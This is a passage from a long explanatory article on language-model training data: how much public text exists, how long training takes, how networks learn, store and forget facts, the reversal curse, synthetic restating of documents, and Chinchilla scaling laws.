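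If they grew 2.4-fold a year, the largest training sets would have gone from 10 trillion tokens to about 58 trillion by 2026. The published ones are smaller and may even have stopped growing, since Ettinger and colleagues report that Qwen 3, a Chinese model from 2025, used about six times as many tokens as Olmo 3, or some 36 trillion. This may be because good new text is already hard to find, or because developers now get more from using their computing power on later stages of training. Closed developers may also have moved to larger training sets without saying so.

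The 2026 AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University, repeated Epoch AI's range of 2026 to 2032, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*. Yu and Xiong (2026) argue in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* that the supply of human writing, rather than computing power, is becoming the limit on pretraining. But they rely on Epoch AI's work for the size of that supply, so their paper doesn't independently confirm it.

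Whether text is running out also depends on how you count it. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are only 11 per cent of the effective stock of 300 trillion, but between 16 and 65 per cent of the distinct text that Villalobos and colleagues consider usable. By the second measure, a developer couldn't get ten times as much new writing of the same quality from the public web.

### The time it takes to read

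Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 16 hours every day would read 240,000 words a day, or about 88 million a year. At that rate, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, would take roughly 125,000 years to read.

For a cluster of computers, the time is approximately

T = 6 × N × D / S

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and S is the number of arithmetic operations that the whole cluster sustains each second. The 6 is a rule of thumb. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again.

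Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, comes close to the example. It has 405 billion parameters, and training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used up to about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak speed, the cluster would have finished in about 69 days.

That figure assumes that nothing breaks. Ettinger and colleagues published the training times for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter version, which was trained on 512 H100 chips for about 9.5 days and then on 1,024 for another 35. At 1,960 tokens a second per chip, the cluster could have read 6.9 trillion tokens in that time. It read 5.5 trillion, having lost about a fifth of its capacity to crashes, restarts and other engineering problems.

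Trinity Large, from 2026, read three times as much text with only about a quarter more computation. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which much of the network is divided into separate blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. The model uses only 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, so N in the formula is 13 billion and the total is 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Pretraining took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, said in VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made, open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look* that the previous generation of chips would probably have needed two to three months.

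| Model | Chips | Tokens | Training time | Time for one person to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | about 16,000 H100 | 15.6 trillion | 69 days (calculated) | 134,000 years |
| Olmo 3 32B | 512, then 1,024 H100 | 5.5 trillion | 44.5 days | 47,000 years |
| Trinity Large | 2,048 B300 | 17 trillion | 33 days | 146,000 years |

The times don't include collecting and cleaning the text, or the later stages of training. Olmo 3's first reasoning model was ready about 56 days after the start of pretraining.

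In the Olmo run, each chip read about 88,000 words a minute, some 350 times as fast as the person in the example. One chip running day and night would have needed 89 years to read the corpus. The cluster was faster because the text was divided among hundreds of chips.

They can divide it because a network doesn't have to finish one document before starting another. Trinity Large's training text came in batches, which grew to 16,384 passages of 8,192 tokens each. Each chip took a share of the passages and calculated how the parameters should change to predict that share better. The cluster then combined the results and changed the parameters once per batch, only about 140,000 times in the whole run. A full batch held about 100 million words, more than the imaginary reader reads in a year, and Trinity Large read one roughly every 20 seconds.

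If one batch contains both a chemistry primer and a research article that assumes the reader knows the primer, the network processes the article as though it had not been trained on the primer, so it gets less out of the article than a student who read the two in order. Larger batches save time only up to a point, known as the critical batch size. Beyond it, doubling the text behind each change no longer halves the number of changes needed, so the model uses more text to reach the same level. Developers in a hurry may therefore accept somewhat lower sample efficiency. Sirovatka and colleagues chose a training method called Muon partly because it tolerates larger batches.

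The composition of a batch matters too. The same team worried that long documents spanned several consecutive batches and biased each batch towards a few subjects, a bias the network then had to unlearn, so they began drawing passages at random from a large pool of open documents. In a small experiment, training without the pool needed batches about twice as large to keep the loss as steady from step to step.

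### What public text leaves out

Reading faster doesn't help a machine learn what nobody has published. Much writing is private, including medical notes, company e-mails and most messages between friends. Epoch AI leaves this material out of its estimate because using it at scale would raise legal problems and because it is scattered across competing platforms. A model that has learned from textbooks how doctors diagnose appendicitis still can't learn how often a particular hospital got the diagnosis wrong if the hospital never released the figures. Some developers now pay experts to write material that the public web lacks.

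Other knowledge was once public but is no longer online. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates that between 2 and 16 per cent of web links stop working each year. After ten years, 82 per cent of links would still work at the lower rate and 17 per cent at the higher one. Archives such as Common Crawl keep copies of some lost pages, but only those their crawlers visited.

Many skills have never been written down. An experienced machinist can hear that a lathe is cutting badly, and a baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough. They might struggle to explain how they know, and most never try. Manuals and forums contain some of this knowledge, usually what is easiest to put into words. Some of the rest may depend on senses that a text-trained model doesn't have.

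The world has about 7,000 living languages, but Trinity Large's makers chose data for only English and 14 others, all with tens of millions of speakers or more. People who speak a language with few websites may know a great deal about local plants, land disputes or family history that no crawler will find. Translation can't fill this gap because nobody has written that knowledge down.

Reading also can't supply the results of experiments that nobody has done. A model might combine two published findings and correctly predict a third, and some such predictions could be valuable. But if the existing evidence fits two theories equally well, as with the theories of gravity in the last section, only a new observation can decide between them. Researchers also often don't publish failed experiments, and a model that reads only about the successes may overestimate how reliably a method works.

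Finally, the corpus stops at some date, called the cutoff, and the model's parameters contain nothing about later events. Even a fast training run leaves a model weeks out of date when it finishes, and people then use it for months. Developers often let a finished model search the web for newer information.

A model can fail to answer a question even when the answer is in the text it has read. DeepSeek tested its two V4 models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, after pretraining but before any further training. V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, answered 30 per cent correctly, and V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, answered 55 per cent. The two models had read almost the same amount of text, apparently from largely the same corpus, and differed mainly in size. The text that V4-Flash had read therefore probably contained many of the answers it missed.

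## How facts pass from text into a network

Language models can answer questions in more fields than any one person could study. GPQA Diamond, a widely used test, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard even for someone with a search engine. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, including ancient languages and advanced mathematics. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 questions with short factual answers, such as the year in which somebody won a minor prize. In November 2025 Google reported that its Gemini 3 Pro, without tools, scored 91.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond, 37.5 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and 72.1 per cent on SimpleQA Verified. Google measured these scores itself, and later models have probably scored higher.

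The tests mix recall and reasoning in different proportions. A typical GPQA question combines a few textbook facts with several steps of working, so a model can raise its score by reasoning for longer without having learned anything new. Many questions in Humanity's Last Exam need both an obscure fact and a long derivation, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact or failed at the derivation. SimpleQA comes closest to measuring how much has passed from the text into the network, because its questions are about facts that nobody can work out, such as the year of a minor prize. On that test, the larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models did far better than the smaller one, although both were trained on almost the same text.

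### One fact during training

To study how a network learns a fact, researchers need one that can't have been in its earlier training data. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, had GPT-4 write 120 Wikipedia-style passages about things that don't exist. One describes the fortieth government of Mars, led by a statesman called Zorgon. The team then resumed pretraining on partly trained versions of OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model, with the invented passages mixed into the ordinary text.

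The model read 40 of the passages ten times in identical words, another 40 ten times in different paraphrases, and the last 40 once. The repeats came 100 training steps apart, with about 4 million tokens per step, so the model read about 400 million tokens of other text between one mention of Zorgon and the next. Training continued for another 1,500 steps after the last repeats.

For each passage, the team wrote 15 unfinished sentences and tracked the probability that the model gave to the right ending of each one. Five sentences came straight from the passage, five reworded it, and five required the model to combine several of the passage's statements.

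The probability rose as soon as the model had trained on a passage and peaked within about 50 steps. It then fell as the model trained on other text, but it stayed above its starting point, so the next mention added to what remained. The first mention added the most, and each later one added roughly the same amount on a logarithmic scale. The gain was largest for sentences copied from the passage and smallest for those that combined statements.

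To see how such gains add up, suppose the right ending starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each reading multiplies it by 1.5. If nothing faded, 16 readings would bring it above one half. If half of each gain, on a logarithmic scale, faded before the next reading, it would take 30. A test that only marked answers right or wrong would show no learning for most of that time, because the model would still answer wrongly. Chang and colleagues measured probabilities for this reason, though they didn't test when their model would begin to answer correctly.

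Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. If R is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak, then between two times t₁ and t₂

change in R ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, a, the share of the original gain lost with each tenfold increase in steps, was usually between 0.2 and 0.25 for copied and reworded sentences. If a were 0.22, a model that had kept 80 per cent of the gain after 100 steps would keep 58 per cent after 1,000 and 36 per cent after 10,000.

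If these lines are extended, they reach zero between about 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens after the last mention, depending on the kind of sentence and the stage of training. Chang and colleagues infer that there is a learnability threshold, a gap between mentions beyond which each gain disappears before the next arrives and the model never learns the fact, however long it trains. With a threshold of 90 billion tokens, a fact would need about 60 evenly spaced mentions in Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens, and about 370 in the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used. A larger corpus therefore doesn't help with a rare fact unless it also mentions that fact more often.

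The existence of such a threshold is more believable than its exact value. The team followed the passages for only about 6 billion tokens after the last mention, so the point of complete loss is more than ten times further out than anything they observed. They also expect the threshold to vary with the number of related facts in the corpus. Forgetting also slows towards the end of pretraining, because developers make smaller changes to the parameters, so a network may need fewer mentions to retain a fact if they come late.

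Versions of OLMo trained on 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens all learned about the same amount from each mention of a fact. These results don't support Lenat's theory that a learner who knows more learns faster. But the test was a hard one for the theory, because knowing a lot about the real world gives little help in predicting who governs an imaginary Mars. Network size did make a difference, with the 7-billion-parameter version learning more from each mention than the 1-billion-parameter version.

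Batch size affects how long a model retains facts, as well as speed. When the team cut the batch to a sixteenth of its usual size, each mention of a fact had a larger effect, but the model forgot it sooner. For reworded sentences in the middle of training, the projected point of complete loss fell from about 87 billion tokens to 2.5 billion, a factor of 35. Most of that drop occurs because the smaller batch changes the parameters sixteen times as often for the same amount of text. Measured in parameter changes instead of tokens, the fact lasted a little under half as long. Very large batches may waste some text on average, as the last section explained, but they probably help a model retain facts that seldom appear in its training text.

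### How much a network can hold

A network might also miss facts because it has no capacity left to store them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training small models only on invented biographies. A program picked each person's details at random, and templates turned them into six sentences, such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." Because the details are random and independent, a model has to memorize them rather than infer them, and the amount of information in each biography is known exactly.

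| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The sixth sentence gives the city where the person works, which follows from the employer, so it adds no information. After training, the researchers added up the model's loss on the words that carry these details, ignoring phrases like "was born on". Subtracting this sum from the total information gives the number of bits the model must have stored.

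A model trained on each fact 1,000 times could store about 2 bits per parameter. This capacity hardly changed with model size, from 1 million to 500 million parameters, or with depth, and it was similar for biographies and lists of random identity codes. With only 100 exposures to each fact, it fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Each mention of a fact counts as an exposure, and the wording usually varies, so a single pass through a large corpus can supply a thousand exposures to a well-known fact.

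At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold 14 billion bits. Leaving aside the names themselves, that is enough for

14 billion ÷ 47.6 ≈ 294 million people

or nearly 1.8 billion separate details. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that this exceeds everything in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks put together. That comparison rests on a rough guess about how much knowledge 20 billion words contain, and the model is 14 times as large as any they tested.

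The same example shows how much text it takes to fill a network's capacity. A biography is about 72 tokens long, and an ideal reader would need to see it only once. To see 294 million biographies 1,000 times each, the model would have to read about 21 trillion tokens, more than Trinity Large's entire corpus. With 100 exposures each, it would store only half as many people but need just over 1 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the text. Filling the second half of the capacity therefore takes far more text than filling the first.

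Most of the text in a real corpus isn't a list of useful facts, which further reduces how much a model learns from it. In another experiment, seven of every eight training tokens came from a pool of biographies so large that each one rarely recurred. This reduced what the model stored from the useful biographies by a factor of 20 when each appeared 100 times, 3 when each appeared 300 times, and 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special token before every useful biography cut the twentyfold loss to twofold, even though the model wasn't told what the token meant. A website's name at the top of each page might have the same effect in an ordinary corpus. Developers have a reason to filter heavily, since useless text takes up a model's capacity as well as training time.

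These results help to explain DeepSeek's scores. V4-Flash, the smaller model, is a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such models store about 1.3 times less than ordinary ones of the same total size. That still leaves room for over 400 billion bits, about thirty times their estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks. Grammar, computer code and dozens of languages also need space, and nobody knows how much. Even so, V4-Flash probably missed 70 per cent of the short questions because many of the answers came up too rarely for it to learn them, rather than because it ran out of space. The larger V4-Pro probably learned more from each mention, as the larger OLMo did.

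Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain a known number of bits and which no rule can shorten. A trained model can compress such a string only if it has memorised some of it, so the number of bits saved measures how much it has memorised. As the researchers added strings, the total memorised rose to a ceiling, which they took as the model's capacity. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so the extra precision mostly goes unused.

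The two figures measure different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a paper on estimating a model's size from the facts it knows, describes the later one as a refinement of the earlier and treats them as a range. Morris and colleagues count every token of a string that the model only has to reproduce. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the details in a biography, though the model must also use some of its parameters to learn English sentences and to connect each detail with a name. They also stopped at 1,000 exposures, while Morris and colleagues trained until the total stopped rising. The figure of 2 bits is more relevant to someone who wants to ask the model questions, but it is optimistic, because few facts on the Internet appear a thousand times among so little other text.

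At either figure, a model has too little capacity to store a copy of all the text it trains on. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens has room for about 0.002 bits per token. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random strings, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text, they stored less about each passage and became better at predicting new ones. Models still reproduce some passages word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that they do so more often when the model is larger, the corpus contains more copies of the passage, or the prompt quotes more of it.

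### Facts that few pages mention

The experiments with invented facts predict that a model's knowledge of the real world should depend heavily on how often people write about each thing. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this on the models of the time in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They used a program to search the training corpora for documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. The more such documents a corpus contained, the more likely a model trained on it was to answer the question correctly. Larger models did better on rare facts, but at the observed rate of improvement, models would have had to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions about the rarest ones.

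This correlation might not be causal, because rare facts may also be harder in other ways. *CoLoTa* (2025), which introduces a test of reasoning about little-known people and things, reports that Kandpal and colleagues also found evidence of a causal link. The work with OLMo also suggests a causal link, because the researchers set how often each fact appeared.

*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) compares four designs for small language models. Two of them, GPT-2 and Llama, are transformers. The other two, xLSTM and Mamba2, are newer alternatives that keep a running summary of the text as they process it. Each design was trained in two sizes, with roughly 200 million and 400 million parameters, in a single pass over the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. To test a model, the researchers gave it several completions for a sentence such as "The capital of Uganda is" and counted the one to which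 it gave the highest probability as its answer.

| Model | Facts in fewer than 1,024 sentences | Facts in 1,024 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 209 million parameters | 26.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 28.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama, 208 million | 29.1% | 88.7% |
| Llama, 360 million | 32.7% | 85.4% |
| Mamba2, 172 million | 26.8% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2, 432 million | 30.5% | 81.4% |

xLSTM scored about the same as GPT-2 on rare facts. All the designs did well on common facts, and the larger version had no consistent advantage there. On rare facts it always did better. The design mattered too, since the smaller Llama beat the larger GPT-2.

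The researchers also fitted a curve for the chance that a model knows a fact after x mentions:

F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Models that learn more from each mention have a higher α. It was 0.084 for the smaller GPT-2 and 0.120 for the larger Llama. Setting F to 50 per cent and solving for x gives n, the number of examples needed to reach that level. This is about 840 mentions for GPT-2 and about 110 for Llama. The fit is loose, as it predicts only 62 per cent for Llama after 1,000 mentions, well below its actual score on common facts. The ratio between the two models is therefore only a rough guide, but it suggests that models with modestly different accuracy can differ greatly in sample efficiency.

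The rankings call for some caution. The counting program counts any sentence naming both Uganda and Kampala as stating the fact, even if it doesn't, and it misses statements spread over two sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li also found nearly the opposite about designs. In their biographies, with 100 exposures, the Llama design stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2's, a gap they traced to one kind of layer that is harder to train. The disagreement may be due to how they modernised GPT-2 before testing it. They changed how it represents word order and switched off a feature that randomly disables connections during training.

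In the Wikipedia experiment, much as in the work on OLMo, accuracy on facts with a given number of mentions rose early in training, as the models learned the language, and then nearly levelled off. A model trained on much more text was not much more accurate on a fact that had appeared eight times in that text. Its total knowledge kept growing because more facts reached a higher number of mentions.

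The models in that comparison had at most half a billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger. But Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review the research in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and conclude that scaling has raised average performance while failures persist on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge. The largest models may nevertheless be nearly large enough to store a big catalogue of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise every fact in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the 100 passes would be harder to provide.

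### Stored but out of reach

A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with one six-sentence biography each and the sentences always in the same order. The model could recite the biographies. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", to teach it to answer questions. When they asked about the other half, it answered almost none of the questions correctly. Larger models and longer training didn't help.

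The model had apparently tied each detail to the text before it instead of to the person's name. When it predicts Anya's employer during training, it has already seen her date of birth, city, university and subject, always in that order. Any combination of those details identifies her, so the model can learn to predict the employer from the whole run of text without ever connecting it with her name, which is all a question supplies. The researchers checked this by training a very simple program to read details from the network's internal state at different points in a biography. When the network had trained on only one version of each biography, the program couldn't recover the employer from the state at the person's name, only from states later in the text.

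Varying the text solved most of the problem. The researchers wrote several biographies of each person from different templates, shuffled the sentences, or replaced "she" with the full name. The name was then the only clue that always came before the employer. The simple program could now read most details at the name, and the model's accuracy on questions rose sharply.

The Internet is more varied than the artificial biographies, so real models are unlikely to fail this badly. When the researchers varied the text for only some of the people, called celebrities, the model also became much better at answering questions about everyone else. Millions of pages about famous people may therefore teach a model to attach facts to names, which it can then do for a person with a single page. Including questions and answers in pretraining also helped: a model trained simultaneously on the biographies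 and on questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the others, even with one version of each biography.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model which learns "A is B" often can't say that B is A. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent's name and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33 per cent of the time.

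Famous people make poor evidence, because the web may contain their names and descriptions in one order far more often than the other. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned models on invented celebrities. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how GPT-4 produced names and descriptions, which the researchers paired at random so that the models couldn't have learned the answers in pretraining. For one group of people the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another group the description came first. No person was in both groups, and each description fitted only one person. When the researchers gave a model the description of someone it had learned about by name, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. The failure occurred in both groups, so it can't be explained by names being harder to produce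 than descriptions.

The likely cause is the training procedure. The network learns to predict each word only from the words before it, so a sentence that starts with Daphne Barrington trains it to produce the film from her name, but not her name from the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this by comparing Llama with GLM, a model that learns to fill gaps in a passage using the words on both sides. On one reversed test, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama scored zero. A different method of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

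Seeing the text on both sides of a gap isn't always enough, however. Allen-Zhu and Li tried BERT, another model that learns by filling gaps, on their biographies. Even when the text was varied, it could answer questions only if the answer was a single word or several independent words, such as the parts of a date.

More text reduces the problem only slowly. Well-known facts appear in both orders across many pages, but most facts are rare, and a rare one may appear in only one order. For this reason, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, expect the failure to remain even in a model trained on the whole Internet. They trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names and titles intact. The sentence about the film would become "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington".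 These models did far better than ordinary models on reversed questions when the total computation was equal. They also did better on standard tests when both kinds of model had the same amount of original text.

Those experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and it is less certain that models in 2026 have the same gap. Leading models still learn mainly by predicting the next token, so the cause remains. But developers now train on trillions of tokens of rephrased text, some of which must state facts in the reverse order. A model that reasons before it answers can also work around the gap. If it learned the fact from director to film and is asked who directed the film, it can list likely directors and check each one in that direction. This works only if the list includes the right director, which is least likely when the director is obscure.

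### Restating a source before training on it

If a network needs repetition and variety, a developer can produce both from a single document. The biography experiments suggest that this is easy. Allen-Zhu and Li found that even shuffling sentences or translating them into French helped, and that a small model can do the rewriting because it doesn't need prior training on the facts. They later found that the variety uses hardly any extra capacity. When Llama 2 rewrote each biography 40 times, a model trained on all the versions could store nearly 2 bits per parameter, about as much as without the rewriting.

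Researchers at Stanford tried this in 2024 with 265 real books and articles, totalling 1.3 million tokens, and named the method synthetic continued pretraining. A language model picked out the people, places and ideas in each text and wrote new passages about how they were connected, producing about 455 million tokens. The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on this new text. Its score on multiple-choice questions about the original texts, answered from memory, rose from about 39 to 56 per cent. Training on the original texts alone did not improve the score.

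In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model generate its own study strategies for each document and apply them to produce new training text, much as a student might turn a chapter into a timeline, a set of questions or an explanation for a friend. The researchers trained models with 8 billion parameters this way on the source documents for two tests. On questions from SimpleQA whose answers are in Wikipedia, accuracy reached 66 per cent, against about 16 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on the same documents. On FinanceBench, whose questions are about company reports, it reached 26 per cent, against about 10 per cent.

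The model had an advantage on SimpleQA because it studied exactly the documents that contained the answers. V4-Pro, which scored 55 per cent on a related set of questions, had to learn its answers from 33 trillion tokens about everything. But the model that studied the documents has only about a two-hundredth of V4-Pro's parameters, so a small network can hold the answers. Wikipedia states them, but ordinary training is bad at getting them from the text into the network. Each reading changes the network only slightly and ties the fact to the wording and order of one passage, and training on other text partly undoes the change. Restating has limits too, since the model still got nearly three-quarters of the questions about company reports wrong.

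Restating a document uses more computation to reduce the amount of human writing a model needs. The model can learn a fact from just one human-written page, or close to one, but it still has to read many tokens. The Stanford experiment used about 350 new tokens for each original one. Restating documents can also lower a model's average loss on ordinary web text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, estimate that simple rephrasing let a small model do as well with about a third less web text.

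The method also depends on a model that can already read well. It lowers n partly by drawing on a rich prior P, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a network could learn from scratch. The rewriting model can also introduce mistakes, and Llama 2 made up details in some of its biographies. A false detail that appears in only one version may fade as other rare facts do, but an error in the source will appear in every version, and the model trained on them will learn it as thoroughly as a true fact.

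Restating a whole corpus many times is too expensive for developers. Ten versions of DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens would come to 330 trillion. A hospital or a law firm can easily restate its own few thousand documents, but a developer working with the public web has to choose which pages to restate. The pages that most need it are the ones whose facts appear nowhere else.

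## How much text an ability costs, and how far the cost can be cut

Restating a page helps a model learn the facts on that page. To estimate how much text a model needs for its abilities as a whole, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and look for a pattern in the loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with a formula:

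L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from its limited text. A and B scale these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The loss uses natural logarithms, so one unit is 1.44 bits. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model trained to test it.

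The first published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 runs from the position and colour of the dots in one of the original charts, then refitted the formula.

| Constant | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

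One clue was the original margins of error, which were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. A lead author of the original paper later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Rounding made the problem worse, since the paper printed β as 0.28, which is enough to inflate the third term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

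B is five times as large in the corrected version, but the higher β mostly offsets it. At 100 billion tokens, E and the third term add up to 2.00 with the original constants and 2.01 with the corrected ones. The two versions' predictions differ more beyond the range of the experiments.

### The price of a small fall in loss

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion in all. With the corrected constants, its predicted loss is

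1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

More parameters and more text could therefore remove only about 8 per cent of the loss, but that 8 per cent matters a great deal. Gopher, an earlier model, was trained with the same amount of computation as Chinchilla, but had four times as many parameters and about a quarter of the text. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only about 0.02 lower than Gopher's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and professional subjects, over seven points more than Gopher.

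When the loss falls by 0.01, the model gives the true next token about 1 per cent more probability on average. The table shows how much extra text a model of fixed size needs to achieve this, using the corrected constants.

| Tokens so far | Loss due to limited text | Extra tokens for a fall of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.458 | 0.6 billion |
| 100 billion | 0.197 | 15 billion |
| 1 trillion | 0.085 | 410 billion |
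| 10 trillion | 0.037 | 14 trillion |

A developer who had already trained on the amount of text in the last row would need about 63 trillion more tokens to lower the loss by another 0.01. The public web may hold only 51 to 204 trillion distinct tokens worth training on, so this step could use up most of what is left. The last two rows lie outside the range of the experiments, so their exact amounts could be far off. The general pattern is more reliable. Halving the loss due to limited text takes nearly seven times as much text with the corrected constants, and about eleven times as much with the original ones.

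### Size as a substitute for text

Larger models learn more from the same text, but in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses the Chinchilla formula to argue that greater size can't bring the amount of text a model needs down to what a person needs. The human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If a synapse does about the same job as a parameter, the brain is perhaps 20 times as large as a leading model, which Patel guesses has about 5 trillion parameters.

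The argument starts from a model that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer who makes the model 1 per cent larger has to give it 1 per cent less text. The loss due to limited size then falls by α per cent of itself, and the loss due to limited text rises by β per cent of itself. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

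The loss due to limited size is therefore β/α times the loss due to limited text, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the loss due to limited text. An infinitely large model loses nothing through its size. It can let the loss due to limited text grow by that factor and still do as well as the original model. Since that loss is proportional to 1/D^β, the infinite model can manage with less text by a factor of

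(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones. Patel rounds it to about 10 and compares it with a gap with people of a thousandfold to a millionfold. He concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

Most of the reduction in text comes from the first tenfold increase in model size. With the corrected constants, a model ten times as large needs 3.5 times less text, and a model a hundred times as large needs 5.3 times less. The largest model would take about 19 times as much computation to train as the smallest, even though it is trained on less text.

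The derivation assumes a model trained at the best ratio of text to size, but developers now usually train on much more text than that because small models are cheaper to run. The loss due to such a model's size is large relative to the loss due to its text, so an infinitely large model could match its total loss with a greater cut in text. If r is the loss due to size divided by the loss due to text, the text needed falls by a factor of (1 + r)^(1/β).

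| Model | Tokens per parameter | Saving with infinite size | Text still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 20 | 7-fold | 190 billion tokens |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 | 11-fold | 1.4 trillion |
| Olmo 3 32B | 172 | 27-fold | 200 billion |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1,875 | 166-fold | 90 billion |

The 166-fold reduction arises because the small model needed a great deal of text to make up for its size, so it challenges Patel's argument less than it appears to. In the last column, which is more informative, even the easiest target takes 90 billion tokens, several hundred times as many as Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood.

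The formula may be unreliable for a brain-sized network trained on a person's lifetime of language, which would have far less than one token per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than about 0.4 tokens per parameter because the formula couldn't fit them. Some of these had losses up to 70 per cent higher than those of models trained with similar computation. If that is typical of models with so few tokens per parameter, size helps even less than Patel calculates. However, nobody knows why these runs went so badly, and a training fault is possible. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the formula on the original runs and reports that its predictions get worse as the predicted models differ more in computation from those used to fit it.

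Patel also relies on the formula's assumption that size and text affect the loss separately. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that they interact. Across two sets of training runs, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. The team, at Meta, proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a power:

L = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

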